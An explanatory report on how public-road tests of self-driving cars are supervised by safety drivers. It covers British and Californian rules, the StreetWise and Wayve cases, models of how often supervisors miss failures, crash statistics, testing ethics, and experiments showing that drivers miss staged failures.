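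For machine learning, the 2020 edition required the safety case to demonstrate that the network's decisions were "reliable and safe" and that its training data represented the operational design domain. A developer who could fully demonstrate this would hardly need a safety driver. Developers testing learned driving software can therefore honestly claim to meet the requirement only in part, and have to make up the difference with evidence about the safety driver.

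For a test with a safety driver, BSI required three things in 2020:

- an explanation of how the company manages complacency, distraction and fatigue
- evidence that the driver has enough time to diagnose a problem and respond safely
- a method of monitoring the driver's performance during the test.

The evidence about time is the most useful because engineers can check it. A good safety case would compare the measured response times of the company's own drivers with the time the authority limits leave for correcting a wrong steer, which can be less than a second. The 2020 edition also advised choosing a route wide enough for the driver's corrections, which would rule out some narrow streets or require lower limits on them.

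In the 2026 edition, BSI added requirements to document changes to the base vehicle and to show that the override controls are robust enough to rely on. These additions are welcome because a safety case that relies mainly on the safety driver is weak if the override can fail.

### Choosing, training and resting safety drivers

The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* sets out what the British government expects of companies that run trials. Under the November 2023 edition, safety drivers on public roads must hold a licence for the type of vehicle they are supervising. The code strongly recommends several years' driving experience, and companies should not use anyone whose record suggests a danger to the public. The department's official page for the code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), records a revision on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety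 driver requirements".

A clean driving record is a sensible minimum for safety drivers, but it does not show that they can supervise software. A separate BSI guide, PAS 1884 (*Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*), covers their training. Drivers learn to handle the base vehicle, then study the test route, the operational design domain, and the conditions for starting and abandoning a test. They also learn how the software normally behaves and how it may go wrong. The guide includes skills tests, refresher training and record keeping. The Department for Transport particularly emphasises practising the switch between software and human control, and prefers drivers to have extensive experience on closed roads or test tracks first.

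Skills tests can exclude clearly unsuitable people, but they can't show that a driver's miss rate is low. If an instructor on a track triggers 20 faults and passes only drivers who correct all of them, someone who misses one fault in a hundred has about an 80 per cent chance of passing, and someone who misses one in seven still has about a 5 per cent chance. Candidates also know they are being tested, so they are probably more alert than they will be in the fourth hour of an uneventful shift.

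The 2023 code sets no maximum shift length. It suggests that companies limit both the hours per day and the length of each trial period, and refers them to the general rules on drivers' hours. Those rules are a poor guide to how long a person can supervise. British lorry drivers, for example, may drive for four and a half hours before they must take a 45-minute break, but they are steering all that time, while a safety driver may only be watching.

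The robotaxi company Waymo published a more systematic approach in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favarò, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), which covers preventing fatigue, monitoring for it during on-road testing, and reducing the risk once it appears. This is better than a shift limit alone, since a driver can arrive tired for reasons unrelated to the rota. But the paper is a company's description of its own method, so it doesn't establish how many tired drivers the method catches. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, because a well-rested driver can still get bored or look at a phone.

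None of these British documents requires a second person. The 2023 code advises companies to consider one to improve safety and prevent exhaustion. In 2020, BSI gave the example of a colleague who manages the computer systems so that the driver doesn't have to look at them. A second person costs another salary and takes up a seat, so this advice is easy to drop when a company moves from testing to carrying passengers.

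### From simulation to the street

The Department for Transport expects companies to test each version of the software on the bench and in simulation, then on a closed track, and only then on public roads. Companies decide for themselves when they have tested enough, and should keep the evidence. They should record which version is running in each car.

This sequence suits software that is built one feature at a time. Engineers can add code for roundabouts, test it on a track and then move to the road. But when they retrain a learned driver to handle roundabouts better, its behaviour at zebra crossings may also change, so in principle they need to repeat all the track tests. Few companies could do that every time. A realistic compromise is to run a large fixed set of simulations on each new version, repeat a smaller set of track tests, and then treat the first days on the road as the riskiest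 and so use experienced drivers and easy routes.

Loba and colleagues describe a stricter procedure from UNICARagil, a German research project that built four automated vehicles from scratch. They defined five release stages:

1. manual driving on a test site at up to about 5 km/h
2. manual driving on a test site without that speed limit
3. automated driving in a controlled environment with safety drivers
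4. rehearsal of the public demonstration without guests
5. public demonstration on a test track.

Before each stage, the developers of each component had to document their tests and formally release their part. Safety engineers compared this evidence with the hazards they had identified, and an independent certification agency recommended for or against release. A committee then judged the remaining risk. The project reached the last stage in May 2023, when the vehicles drove without drivers on a track and three of them carried passengers.

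According to Loba and colleagues, the process improved communication about risk inside the project and exposed design conflicts. They are assessing their own procedure, but the effect is plausible, because an engineer who has to sign for the brakes has a good reason to mention a doubt about them. Loba and colleagues also note that Waymo reports a "rigorous release process" for each software change but does not disclose its criteria for moving from the track to the road or for removing the safety driver. They see no public debate about how much risk a prototype may reasonably pose, so a release committee has to use its own judgement.

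### StreetWise: a safety case for south London

TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) is the public version of a safety case for tests between Croydon and Bromley. TRL, a British transport research organisation, wrote the case with FiveAI, the start-up that ran the cars. The trial had public funding, and FiveAI planned to carry selected members of the public free of charge.

The argument first restricts the cars to a known route of about 11 km in each direction, mostly on single-carriageway urban roads with a speed limit of 30 mph or less. TRL examined the route for hazards and studied police records of where people had been killed or seriously injured. FiveAI could then prepare for particular junctions instead of for London in general.

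The risk assessment then lists each hazardous situation with its causes, the people it could harm and the measures against it. The published hazards include collisions in automated or manual driving, unsafe acts by other road users, injuries to passengers getting in or out, a passenger falling ill, and "Safety Driver impairment or distraction". The last matters most because TRL names the safety driver as the primary protection against the risks of automated driving, so a driver who stops paying attention leaves the car without its main protection against most of the other hazards.

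FiveAI relied largely on organisational measures. Safety drivers took track and road training, including an externally taught course on advanced driving and spotting hazards. The company limited their driving time and assessed their performance and workload. A test engineer always sat in the front passenger seat, monitored the software and told the driver to take over if the system had a problem, so the driver did not have to watch a screen. This helped less with failures that did not show on the display. If the software missed a pedestrian, the engineer would have no more warning than the driver and might be looking down when the pedestrian stepped out.

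The cars were 2015 to 2017 Ford Mondeo hybrids. TRL reports that the modifications stayed within Ford's specifications and left the factory driver-assistance functions active and unaffected. This is a significant advantage over a car whose developer has disabled the emergency braking. However, the public version gives no test results for the driver-assistance functions while the software was driving.

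FiveAI checked software updates in simulation and against recordings of real drives before trying new features at Millbrook Proving Ground. FiveAI and TRL then reviewed the track results, and the cars drove on the road without passengers before carrying any. Before any change in what the software could do was approved, TRL assessed safety and the insurer Direct Line assessed liability. Reports of incidents and disengagements led to further changes, and a serious incident could ground the whole fleet.

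TRL's independence was limited because it wrote the safety case and belonged to the project consortium while also acting as the independent safety assessor. One of its staff was also the technical author of the 2020 edition of PAS 1881, and FiveAI sat on that document's steering group. Such overlaps are understandable in a small field, where the people who know a new technology best are often already working on it. But a reviewer who helped to write an argument is likely to find it convincing. Direct Line was also a partner, although an insurer that would have to pay for a crash has a more direct reason to be sceptical.

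The published safety case does not include a maximum shift length, a pass mark for drivers or an intervention rate. Some of these may be in the full version, which FiveAI provided to the boroughs and insurers. The public version shows how FiveAI organised the trial, but an outsider cannot use it to estimate how likely the trial was to hurt someone.

### Permission to test

British law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready and able to take control. The operator doesn't have to be in the car, provided they can still control it. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* (updated May 2026), a trial under the code needs no permit or approval. A company has to apply for a special order only if the vehicle needs an exemption from construction or lighting rules. Trials in London don't always need permission from Transport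 for London (TfL), but TfL (2025) encourages companies to tell it about them.

A court may still consider a company's failure to follow the code when deciding liability, though following it doesn't guarantee protection. So the British system relies more on companies' fear of the consequences after a crash than on inspection before one. This works better with a company that has a lot to lose than with a start-up that has almost run out of money.

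Under California's rules as they applied in 2025, a company needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before testing on public roads, and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The test driver had to sit in the driving seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. Drivers also had to complete the company's training programme, have held a licence for three years, and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. The department proposed extensive changes to its rules in 2025. The state can suspend a permit, a power it would not have under a voluntary code. But the department relied on each company to train its own drivers, so the permit was not an independent check on how well they supervised the car.

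Germany also requires a permit to test prototypes on public roads, as Loba and colleagues note, and technical approval is part of obtaining one. This gives an outside authority a chance to find a badly converted steering system before the car is tested on public roads. It also delays testing, particularly if a developer has to return to the authority after a major change. An authority can inspect brakes and override controls once and rely on the result for months, but a learned driver may change every week. A sensible permit would therefore cover the interface, the base vehicle and the safety driver programme in detail, and set conditions on software changes without requiring approval for each one.

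Britain now has a separate permit for passenger services without a driver, the automated passenger services permit, which became available on 15 May 2026. Alexander (2025), then transport secretary, explained that existing taxi, private hire and bus laws were difficult to apply to such services. The vehicle first needs regulatory approval and registration, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Burges Salmon, another law firm, explains that a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Permits can last up to five years, but Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) reports that the first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months.

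| Activity | Permission needed in advance | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| UK trial under the code | None, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Safety driver or operator, in or out of the car |
| London private hire service | Licences for the operator, driver and car | Licensed driver in the driving seat |
| UK automated passenger service | Vehicle approval, permit and local consent | No safety driver required |
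| California test with a driver (2025 rules) | State testing permit | Trained test driver in the driving seat |

### Wayve and Uber in London

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in Ford Mach-Es that Wayve's learned driver controls. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs. The companies did not use the new permits. TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

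A private hire trip needs three licences from the same authority, one each for the operator, the driver and the car. newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) reports that Uber already had an operator's licence and Wayve's safety drivers had private hire licences, so only the cars still needed licensing. TfL inspected the cars against its policy and safety standards, and the trips also come under the government's trialling code, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. But TfL did not license the cars as automated vehicles, so the licences do not guarantee that the network can drive safely by itself.

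A licensed driver has to sit in the driving seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car, even while the software is driving. Popa cites a Bloomberg reporter who took a ride and described the driver's hands as hovering over the steering wheel. This is the right position because a driver has so little time to correct a wrong steer, but it is tiring to hold for a whole shift.

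This arrangement gives the driver a strong personal reason to pay attention, but it is also hard on them. They answer for the mistakes of a network that other people trained, on journeys that passengers choose, and they may have less than a second to act. The trialling code makes the organisation running a trial responsible for its safety, so the driver's legal duty doesn't relieve Wayve of its own. Wayve also largely determines how difficult the driver's job is, because it sets the length of shifts and the authority limits and chooses which version of the network is in the car.

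A safety case is harder to write for this service than for StreetWise because the service covers many more roads. At launch, riders could travel anywhere in London except to and from airports, according to Wayve (2026). For StreetWise, TRL could study one route between Croydon and Bromley, but nobody can inspect every junction in London in the same detail. Wayve can assess types of road instead and exclude the worst places, but its drivers will sometimes meet a hazard that no one has assessed. The 2026 edition of PAS 1881 requires route assessments, and a service like this will test how far a developer can generalise them.

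Passengers also add to the safety driver's work. They may ask questions, feel ill or try to get out in traffic, and a driver who turns round to help is no longer supervising the car. In August 2026 the London Assembly's Transport Committee still had many questions about safeguarding passengers and did not expect TfL to approve fully driverless operation at that stage. Pedestrians and cyclists cannot opt out of being near a Wayve car, as riders can by switching to an ordinary car before it arrives, so their safety is the more important test of whether the arrangement is acceptable.

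Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at Warwick, says the immediate value of the supervised stage lies in "the safety evidence it can generate" (*Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments on self-driving*, University of Warwick). The amount of evidence will be modest. If 15 cars each drive 200 km a day for a year, they will cover about 1.1 million km, while British roads have roughly one death per 300 million km. A year without a death would therefore provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Interventions and near misses will be much more informative, especially if Wayve records how late each intervention came. Popa reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process by early September, so there is time to collect this data.

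### Who answers for the base vehicle

A developer's safety case depends on brakes and steering that another company designed. The carmaker tested them for a human driver, and may not know or approve of what the developer has connected to them. If a converted car fails to brake, the fault could be in the carmaker's parts, the converter's interface or the developer's software, and each company may reasonably suspect the others.

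The American company Aurora had a similar problem with its lorries. At the start of May 2025, it announced that they were carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driving seat. About two weeks later, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the manufacturer PACCAR had asked Aurora to put a person back in that seat because some parts of the base vehicle were prototypes. Aurora maintained that its lorries were safe without one, but it moved an observer from the back of the cab to the front as PACCAR had asked.

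Aurora and PACCAR could both have been reasonable. Aurora had its own safety case, while PACCAR was in the best position to know how its parts might fail and would share the blame if they did. PACCAR was a supplier, not a regulator, and Aurora complied with its request because it needed PACCAR's trucks. A developer that buys ordinary cars and converts them has no such partner overseeing its work. The carmaker has tested the parts in large numbers, but it may never find out how the developer has modified them.

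Aurora also said that its software, not the observer, was still responsible for driving, so the person in the truck's driving seat was not a safety driver in the usual sense. A rule that requires somebody to sit there is easy to enforce because a police officer can check it from the pavement, but it is much harder to check whether that person is supervising.

### Evidence that a driver was watching

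The 2023 trialling code recommends that test cars record, at least ten times a second, whether the software or a human is in control, what steering and braking commands the car receives, and when the safety driver intervenes. It suggests recording 50 times a second from 30 seconds before a crash to 15 seconds after. At 30 mph, a car travels 27 centimetres between records at that rate. Investigators could use these data to establish whether the software or a human was driving and when the safety driver started to brake.

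Records of commands and interventions show very little about a driver who doesn't act. On an uneventful trip, a driver who watched every crossing and one who looked out of the side window may leave identical records. For this reason, the Department for Transport also expects companies to monitor their drivers' awareness and record distraction. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Arizona require developers to have a plan for managing driver inattention.

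Companies can collect direct evidence of driver alertness with a camera that tracks where the driver is looking, or by timing drivers' responses to faults that an instructor triggers without warning on a track. They could publish the results in their safety cases, along with the share of interventions that came too late. According to the public StreetWise safety case, FiveAI treated distraction as a hazard, limited driving hours and gave a second person the job of watching the system. The case contains no measurements of how alert the drivers were.

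## Mathematical models of supervised testing

A developer can calculate how alert its safety drivers need to be without having measured how alert they are. The calculation multiplies the rate of dangerous software failures by the fraction of these failures that the safety driver misses. The two numbers affect each other, and both are hard to measure.

### The basic model

Count a software failure as dangerous if it would end in a crash unless somebody intervened. If the software produces f dangerous failures per mile and the safety driver misses a share m of them, then n miles of driving bring f × n dangerous failures and f × n × m crashes. Dividing by n gives:

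crashes caused by the software per mile = f × m

This leaves out crashes that other road users cause and crashes that the safety driver causes by taking over badly, for instance by braking hard in front of a van when the software was driving correctly.

The share of mistakes that a monitor catches depends on which mistakes it has to catch. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call the kind of shortcut that the formula seems to offer "illusory". A developer taking this shortcut would count the software's failures on the road, test its drivers on a track and multiply the results, because each factor seems much easier to measure than the crash rate.

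Suppose the software makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes. In 900 of them it brakes too late for a queue, and the safety driver misses one in 1,000 of these. In the other 100 it drifts gently out of its lane, and the driver misses one in 100. The expected number of crashes is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the overall miss rate is 0.19 per cent. If the developer fixes all the late braking, dangerous mistakes fall by 90 per cent but expected crashes fall only from 1.9 to 1. A developer who used the old miss rate would predict 0.19 crashes, about a fifth of the correct figure.

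In this example the software at least becomes safer. Terrosi and colleagues found that more training can also make a car with a safety monitor crash more often. They simulated a car with a learned driver and an automatic monitor, which detected obstacles with a laser scanner and applied the brakes. They tested the network at five stages of its training, in 2,400 scenarios each. In heavy vehicle traffic, the most trained version crashed 26 per cent less often than an earlier one when it drove alone, but 18 per cent more often with the monitor switched on. The monitor's miss rate had risen from 25 to 40 per cent. Assuming an unchanged miss rate would have understated the crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic levels.

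Without the monitor, even the best version of the simulated car crashed about every two to three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can happen. Their monitor was a fixed program, so the whole effect came from a change in the kinds of mistakes the network made, whereas a human monitor can also stop paying attention.

### Koopman and Osyk's five regions

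Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people supervise less well as failures become rarer, so better software can make the safety driver's job harder. They want a safety case to support three claims: that the safety driver is alert and can respond in time, that the driver handles failures adequately, and that the software fails in a way a human can supervise. The third claim is unusual because it requires more of the software than a low failure rate.

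They divide the software's progress into five regions:

1. **Constant dangerous failures.** The car tries to leave the road every few seconds. The safety driver should end the test, and the developer should not have brought the car onto a public road.
2. **Fairly frequent failures.** The car mostly drives well, but the driver expects a mistake within seconds or minutes and is likely to stay attentive. The main risks are a poor response and, eventually, fatigue.
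3. **Infrequent failures.** The driver starts to lose focus, while the software still fails often enough to hurt people.
4. **Very infrequent failures, mostly with a warning.** The software is nearly safe enough by itself and detects most of its own failures. Even a rather disengaged driver may cope if the warning comes early enough.
5. **Almost no failures.** The driver is there in case the developer is wrong about this.

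Koopman and Osyk consider infrequent failures the most dangerous region and call it the "valley of degraded supervision". By their argument, a company should monitor and retrain its drivers more rigorously when its software moves from the second region to the third, even though the improvement may tempt it to relax supervision, for example by removing the second person from the car.

However, their published curves are hypothetical. One is for people who supervise relatively well and the other is for people who supervise worse, and the test car is more dangerous than an ordinary car only on the second. The curves show that a valley is possible, but not how deep it is or at what failure rate it starts. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) reasonably repeats the argument to justify a driver-monitoring system, but adds no independent evidence.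 Miss rates measured in experiments are a better guide.

The simple product may also be too pessimistic. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, the technology writer Brad Templeton says the car's errors and the driver's should be "reasonably independent", and that drivers may concentrate harder in complicated traffic, where the software is most likely to fail. This extra concentration would help at a busy junction, but much less with a pedestrian on an empty road at night. Templeton also accepts that drivers become complacent, and suggests there may be a "valley of danger" between poor and excellent software.

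His example is cruise control, which needs a human's help every few miles, so drivers stay alert. He concludes that no system is too poor to test with a safety driver. This goes too far, because cruise control fails in a few familiar ways and never steers, whereas an immature network may swerve at any moment, and even a fully alert driver can respond too late.

### A worked example with invented numbers

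Suppose a car's software fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and the safety driver misses one failure in 1,000. The software then causes one crash per million miles. Suppose the developer then makes the software 20 times better, so it fails once every 20,000 miles. If the driver now misses one failure in 20, the software causes a crash every 400,000 miles, two and a half times as often as before.

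These numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the second miss rate:

| Miss rate with the better software | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no change) | 20,000,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 4,000,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 100,000 |

Crashes become more frequent only if the driver's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Here the failure rate shrinks by a factor of 20, so the miss rate would have to grow more than 20-fold. If it grows fivefold, which would still be a serious loss of attention, crashes are a quarter as frequent as before.

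Improving the software eventually makes the tests safer again, because the driver can at worst miss every failure. Once the software alone fails less than once per million miles, the car is safer than it was at the start even if the driver is asleep. But the software has to become 1,000 times more reliable to reach that point, and until then a developer cannot assume that every improvement makes the tests safer.

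At these rates, a driver who covers 100 miles per shift would meet a dangerous failure every ten shifts with the first version and every 200 shifts with the second, or about once a working year. Even one failure every ten shifts is too few to keep a driver alert, but smaller mistakes, such as hesitating at a roundabout or stopping too far from a line, may do so. An update that removes the smaller mistakes but not the dangerous failures could therefore raise the miss rate without improving safety.

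### How little a clean record proves

A developer might use its driving record instead of the model. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn = ln 20, or about 3, so after n miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes no more often than a human driver, the developer needs to drive it without a crash for about three times the average distance between human drivers' crashes.

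For deaths, NHTSA (2026) estimates that the United States had 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, or one every 91 million miles. Templeton gives rough American figures for lesser events and for pedestrian deaths:

| Event | Human drivers: miles per event | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Injury crash | 2 million | 6 million |
| Death | 91 million | 273 million |
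| Pedestrian death | 600 million | 1.8 billion |

The injury figure depends on whether one counts injured people or crashes. RAND, an American research organisation, counts people, and several may be hurt in one crash. Its figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013 would require only 3.9 million miles without an injury. If one event occurs during the run, the required distance increases because the upper bound is then about 4.7/n. Koopman (2018) recommends testing for three to ten times the average distance between mishaps, and the lower end assumes that no mishap occurs.

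A small fleet could not cover these distances in a practical amount of time. The 15-car London fleet imagined earlier would drive about 680,000 miles a year, so it would need nearly nine years to support a claim about injury crashes at the American rate. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives Britain's rate as one death per 192 million miles. At that rate, the same fleet would need almost 850 years to support a claim about deaths.

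Prior evidence can shorten the required run of clean miles, but not by enough. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that the requirement could fall from 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor were already 90 per cent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target, which nobody could honestly claim about a prototype.

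Measuring the miss rate on the road is no quicker than counting crashes. To show that safety drivers miss fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000, a developer needs them to correct about 3,000 in a row. At one failure per 1,000 miles, that takes three million miles, exactly the distance needed to show the same thing by counting crashes. With the better software in the worked example, showing a miss rate below one in 20 takes only 60 corrected failures, but 1.2 million miles of driving. A developer can save time only by triggering failures on purpose, as instructors do in skills tests.

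It is also hard to tell which interventions prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad also studied logs that record how many mistakes an automatic monitor made but not whether each was needless braking or a failure to brake. These logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A company that reports only its number of interventions has a similar problem, because the number doesn't show how many were necessary.

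In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Templeton replies to the mileage argument that it is enough to show a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, and that proving it 10 per cent better is the wrong goal. No teenager could prove their safety to the standard that critics apply to software, yet society lets teenagers drive, watches for accidents and takes away the licences of the worst. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would ban testing until the statistics are complete. But even showing that a car's death rate is not ten times worse than that of human drivers takes 27 million miles without a death, so the evidence for a test fleet has to come mainly from injuries, near misses and late interventions.

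The 3/n bound also applies only to the software and safety driver together. If a million miles pass without a crash because the safety drivers were excellent, that record is no evidence that the software could drive safely without them.

### Adding up miles across software versions

The calculation assumes that the crash rate stays constant, but developers retrain a network in order to change how it drives. If the fleet of 15 cars received a new network every week, each version would cover about 13,000 miles. A week without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 4,400 miles.

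Combining data from different weeks requires an argument that the software versions are alike. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that if conventional safety systems prevent most of the network's failures from causing harm, the car's overall rate might stay roughly constant while the network changes. This argument could work for violent swerves that a fixed authority limit stops, but not for failures to brake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions of learned software is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the networks well enough.

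In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) calculate how much the miles driven by an old version can count as evidence for a new one. They first describe an odd result from earlier work. If an assessor knows only that systems of the new type are usually no worse than systems of the old type, more good experience with the old version raises the guaranteed confidence in the new one up to a point, then lowers it. This happens because overwhelming evidence for the old version may mean it was exceptionally good, and the new one might not match it.

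The problem disappears under a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement, that the new version has some fixed probability of being at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one really was. A typical case is adding an independent safety device to an unchanged system. Even then, if an assessor is 90 per cent sure that an update did no harm, the formula can guarantee no more than 90 per cent confidence in the new version before it has driven anywhere, no matter how much clean driving the old version has done.

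A retrained network rarely meets this assumption. Wayve's early network, for example, got better at stopping behind cars but apparently worse at other driving. A developer can run thousands of simulations to support the claim that an update did no harm, but confidence in every update then depends on the simulator.

Miles may not be interchangeable even when the software stays the same, because software failures may be neither random nor independent (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). If a network fails whenever low sun shines on a wet road, a million miles in dry weather will not reveal the fault, and every car in the fleet may later fail on the same afternoon.

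Bishop and colleagues propose that an assessor calculate how much further a car can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. This is a more modest goal than proving that the car will be safe forever. Driving without accidents extends the permitted distance, and the company expands its fleet only as fast as the calculation allows. The method suits supervised testing well, because a decision about the next month needs far less evidence than one about the next decade. But the guarantee again depends on the car staying as safe as it was, so a major retraining or a tired new group of safety drivers should shorten the distance.

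### The learner driver and the bystander

Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate would not determine how much risk a company may impose on other people. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton admits that testing puts the public at risk and compares it with teaching a teenager to drive. The learner starts in a car park but soon has to drive on real roads, beside an instructor who may have a second brake pedal. Society accepts this danger although the lessons improve only one driver, whereas a developer can correct a test car's mistake in the whole fleet.

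His standard is that a test car and its safety driver should together crash no more often than an ordinary driver. They would then put the public at no more risk than someone delivering a pizza, and for a much better reason. This is a clear and reasonable minimum, but a company can't verify it in advance by counting crash-free miles.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman had already criticized the comparison with human drivers in *a driver test for self driving cars* (2016). He noted that a 12-year-old who handles a car brilliantly and knows every traffic rule still can't get a learner's permit in any American state he knows of. The minimum age is a proxy for maturity, which no driving test measures, and software has no equivalent. Templeton could answer that an attentive safety driver supplies the maturity, as an instructor does for a learner. But a learner needs an instructor for only some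 tens of hours and makes plenty of mistakes in that time, and Templeton himself says that safety driving is harder because it goes on for so long.

Koopman also objects that people outside the car, such as pedestrians, never agreed to take part, whereas a passenger chooses to get in. Reed's ethics case study, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, calls self-driving cars on the freeway an experiment "that few of us have consented to join". Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a writer on autonomous driving who compares the tests with a drug trial and says that a trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. People in a drug trial, unlike bystanders on the road, have volunteered.

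Templeton's best reply is that nobody consents to ordinary traffic either. Every driver puts others at risk, so in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* he proposes judging a company by how much risk it imposes. He estimates that delaying safe self-driving cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more American deaths. By comparison, a prototype that killed someone every million miles, 80 times the human rate, would kill 100 people in 100 million miles of testing. He doesn't recommend such a prototype, and he concedes that the deaths would have brought no benefit if the technology never became safer than people.

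Koopman and Widen describe this trade as moving risk from future road users to present ones, and call it ethically controversial. The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit, and the benefit is uncertain. In his testimony to Congress, *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman adds that companies have strong incentives to cut corners on safety in ways that endanger other road users, so relying on their prudence is unwise.

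Consent alone can't decide the matter, because requiring it would also ban pizza vans. The more damaging objection to Templeton's standard is that an average can hide who gets hurt. Koopman (2023) imagines self-driving cars that halve road deaths but whose victims are all pedestrians. On Templeton's own rough figures, one person dies per 80 million miles and one pedestrian per 600 million. A test fleet that matched the overall rate but killed only pedestrians would kill them at seven and a half times the rate of ordinary traffic. With half as many deaths, the rate would still be almost four times as high.

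This is an extreme case, but test cars partly resemble it. They often drive in cities at up to 30 mph, speeds at which a modern car protects its occupants well but pedestrians have no protection. Koopman and Widen also warn that a new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car on the road even if its driving software makes it more dangerous than it would be with a human driver. A fair comparison would use the same model of car on the same streets with an attentive human driving, and would count harm to pedestrians and cyclists separately.

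The two sides disagree less than their analogies suggest. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman writes that developers should expect defects, and that forbidding imperfect software would basically outlaw road testing at this stage. Templeton wants the risks to pedestrians to get special attention, and thinks companies should pay for protections that don't slow them down. A second person in the car is one such protection.

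*Mutual Benefit* (2024) takes a position between them. It cites a Google test car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included. Developers therefore need to test on public streets, and people on those streets bear some of the risk, so the paper argues that companies should share their data with the public. This would let outsiders check whether a company's safety drivers are catching the failures that the company said they would in its safety case, though sharing data doesn't amount to consent.

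## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Researchers measure miss rates by staging dangerous failures and counting the people who don't correct them. In two experiments that come close to a safety driver's task, people missed about 15 and 28 per cent of the failures. The participants were ordinary drivers and the researchers chose failures that were hard to catch, so safety drivers may miss fewer. If they did as badly, software that failed dangerously once every 1,000 miles would crash every 3,600 to 6,800 miles, which is too often to defend testing it on public roads.

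### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees, each in the driving seat of a Volvo XC90 on a test track. The XC90 followed another car for 30 minutes, mostly at 70 km/h, and drove itself almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a balloon car or a filled rubbish bag.

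The XC90 braked by itself for the first 30 drivers. For the other 76, it neither braked nor warned them, and 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate for such drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent.

All 76 drivers had received reminders to pay attention. In the second experiment, the 16 drivers got a message when they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or for most of a 12-second period. In the third, all 60 drivers got attention reminders, and half also got a reminder whenever their hands had been off the wheel for five seconds. Those 60 had taken a half-hour class with videos, which explained that the car would not detect some obstacles and that they would have to brake or steer. Seven of the 30 who got only the attention reminders crashed, as did nine of the 30 who also got the hands-on-wheel reminders. Seven of those nine had their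 hands on the wheel shortly before crashing.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it wouldn't. One said they had not intervened "because I trusted the car". On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. They gave these ratings after the event, though, so some may have been explaining their inaction to themselves.

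Inattention also played a part. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. But most of those who crashed were looking ahead throughout, and they hesitated much like the driver in the earlier example who waits to see whether the car will brake for a queue.

A safety driver might do better than the participants, because the researchers excluded anyone who worked as a test driver or developed automation, and because the participants had seen the car drive without a fault. In half an hour at 70 km/h, or 35 km, the learned driving software tested in Shanghai would have needed one or two safety-related interventions, so its safety driver would have had good reason to doubt it.

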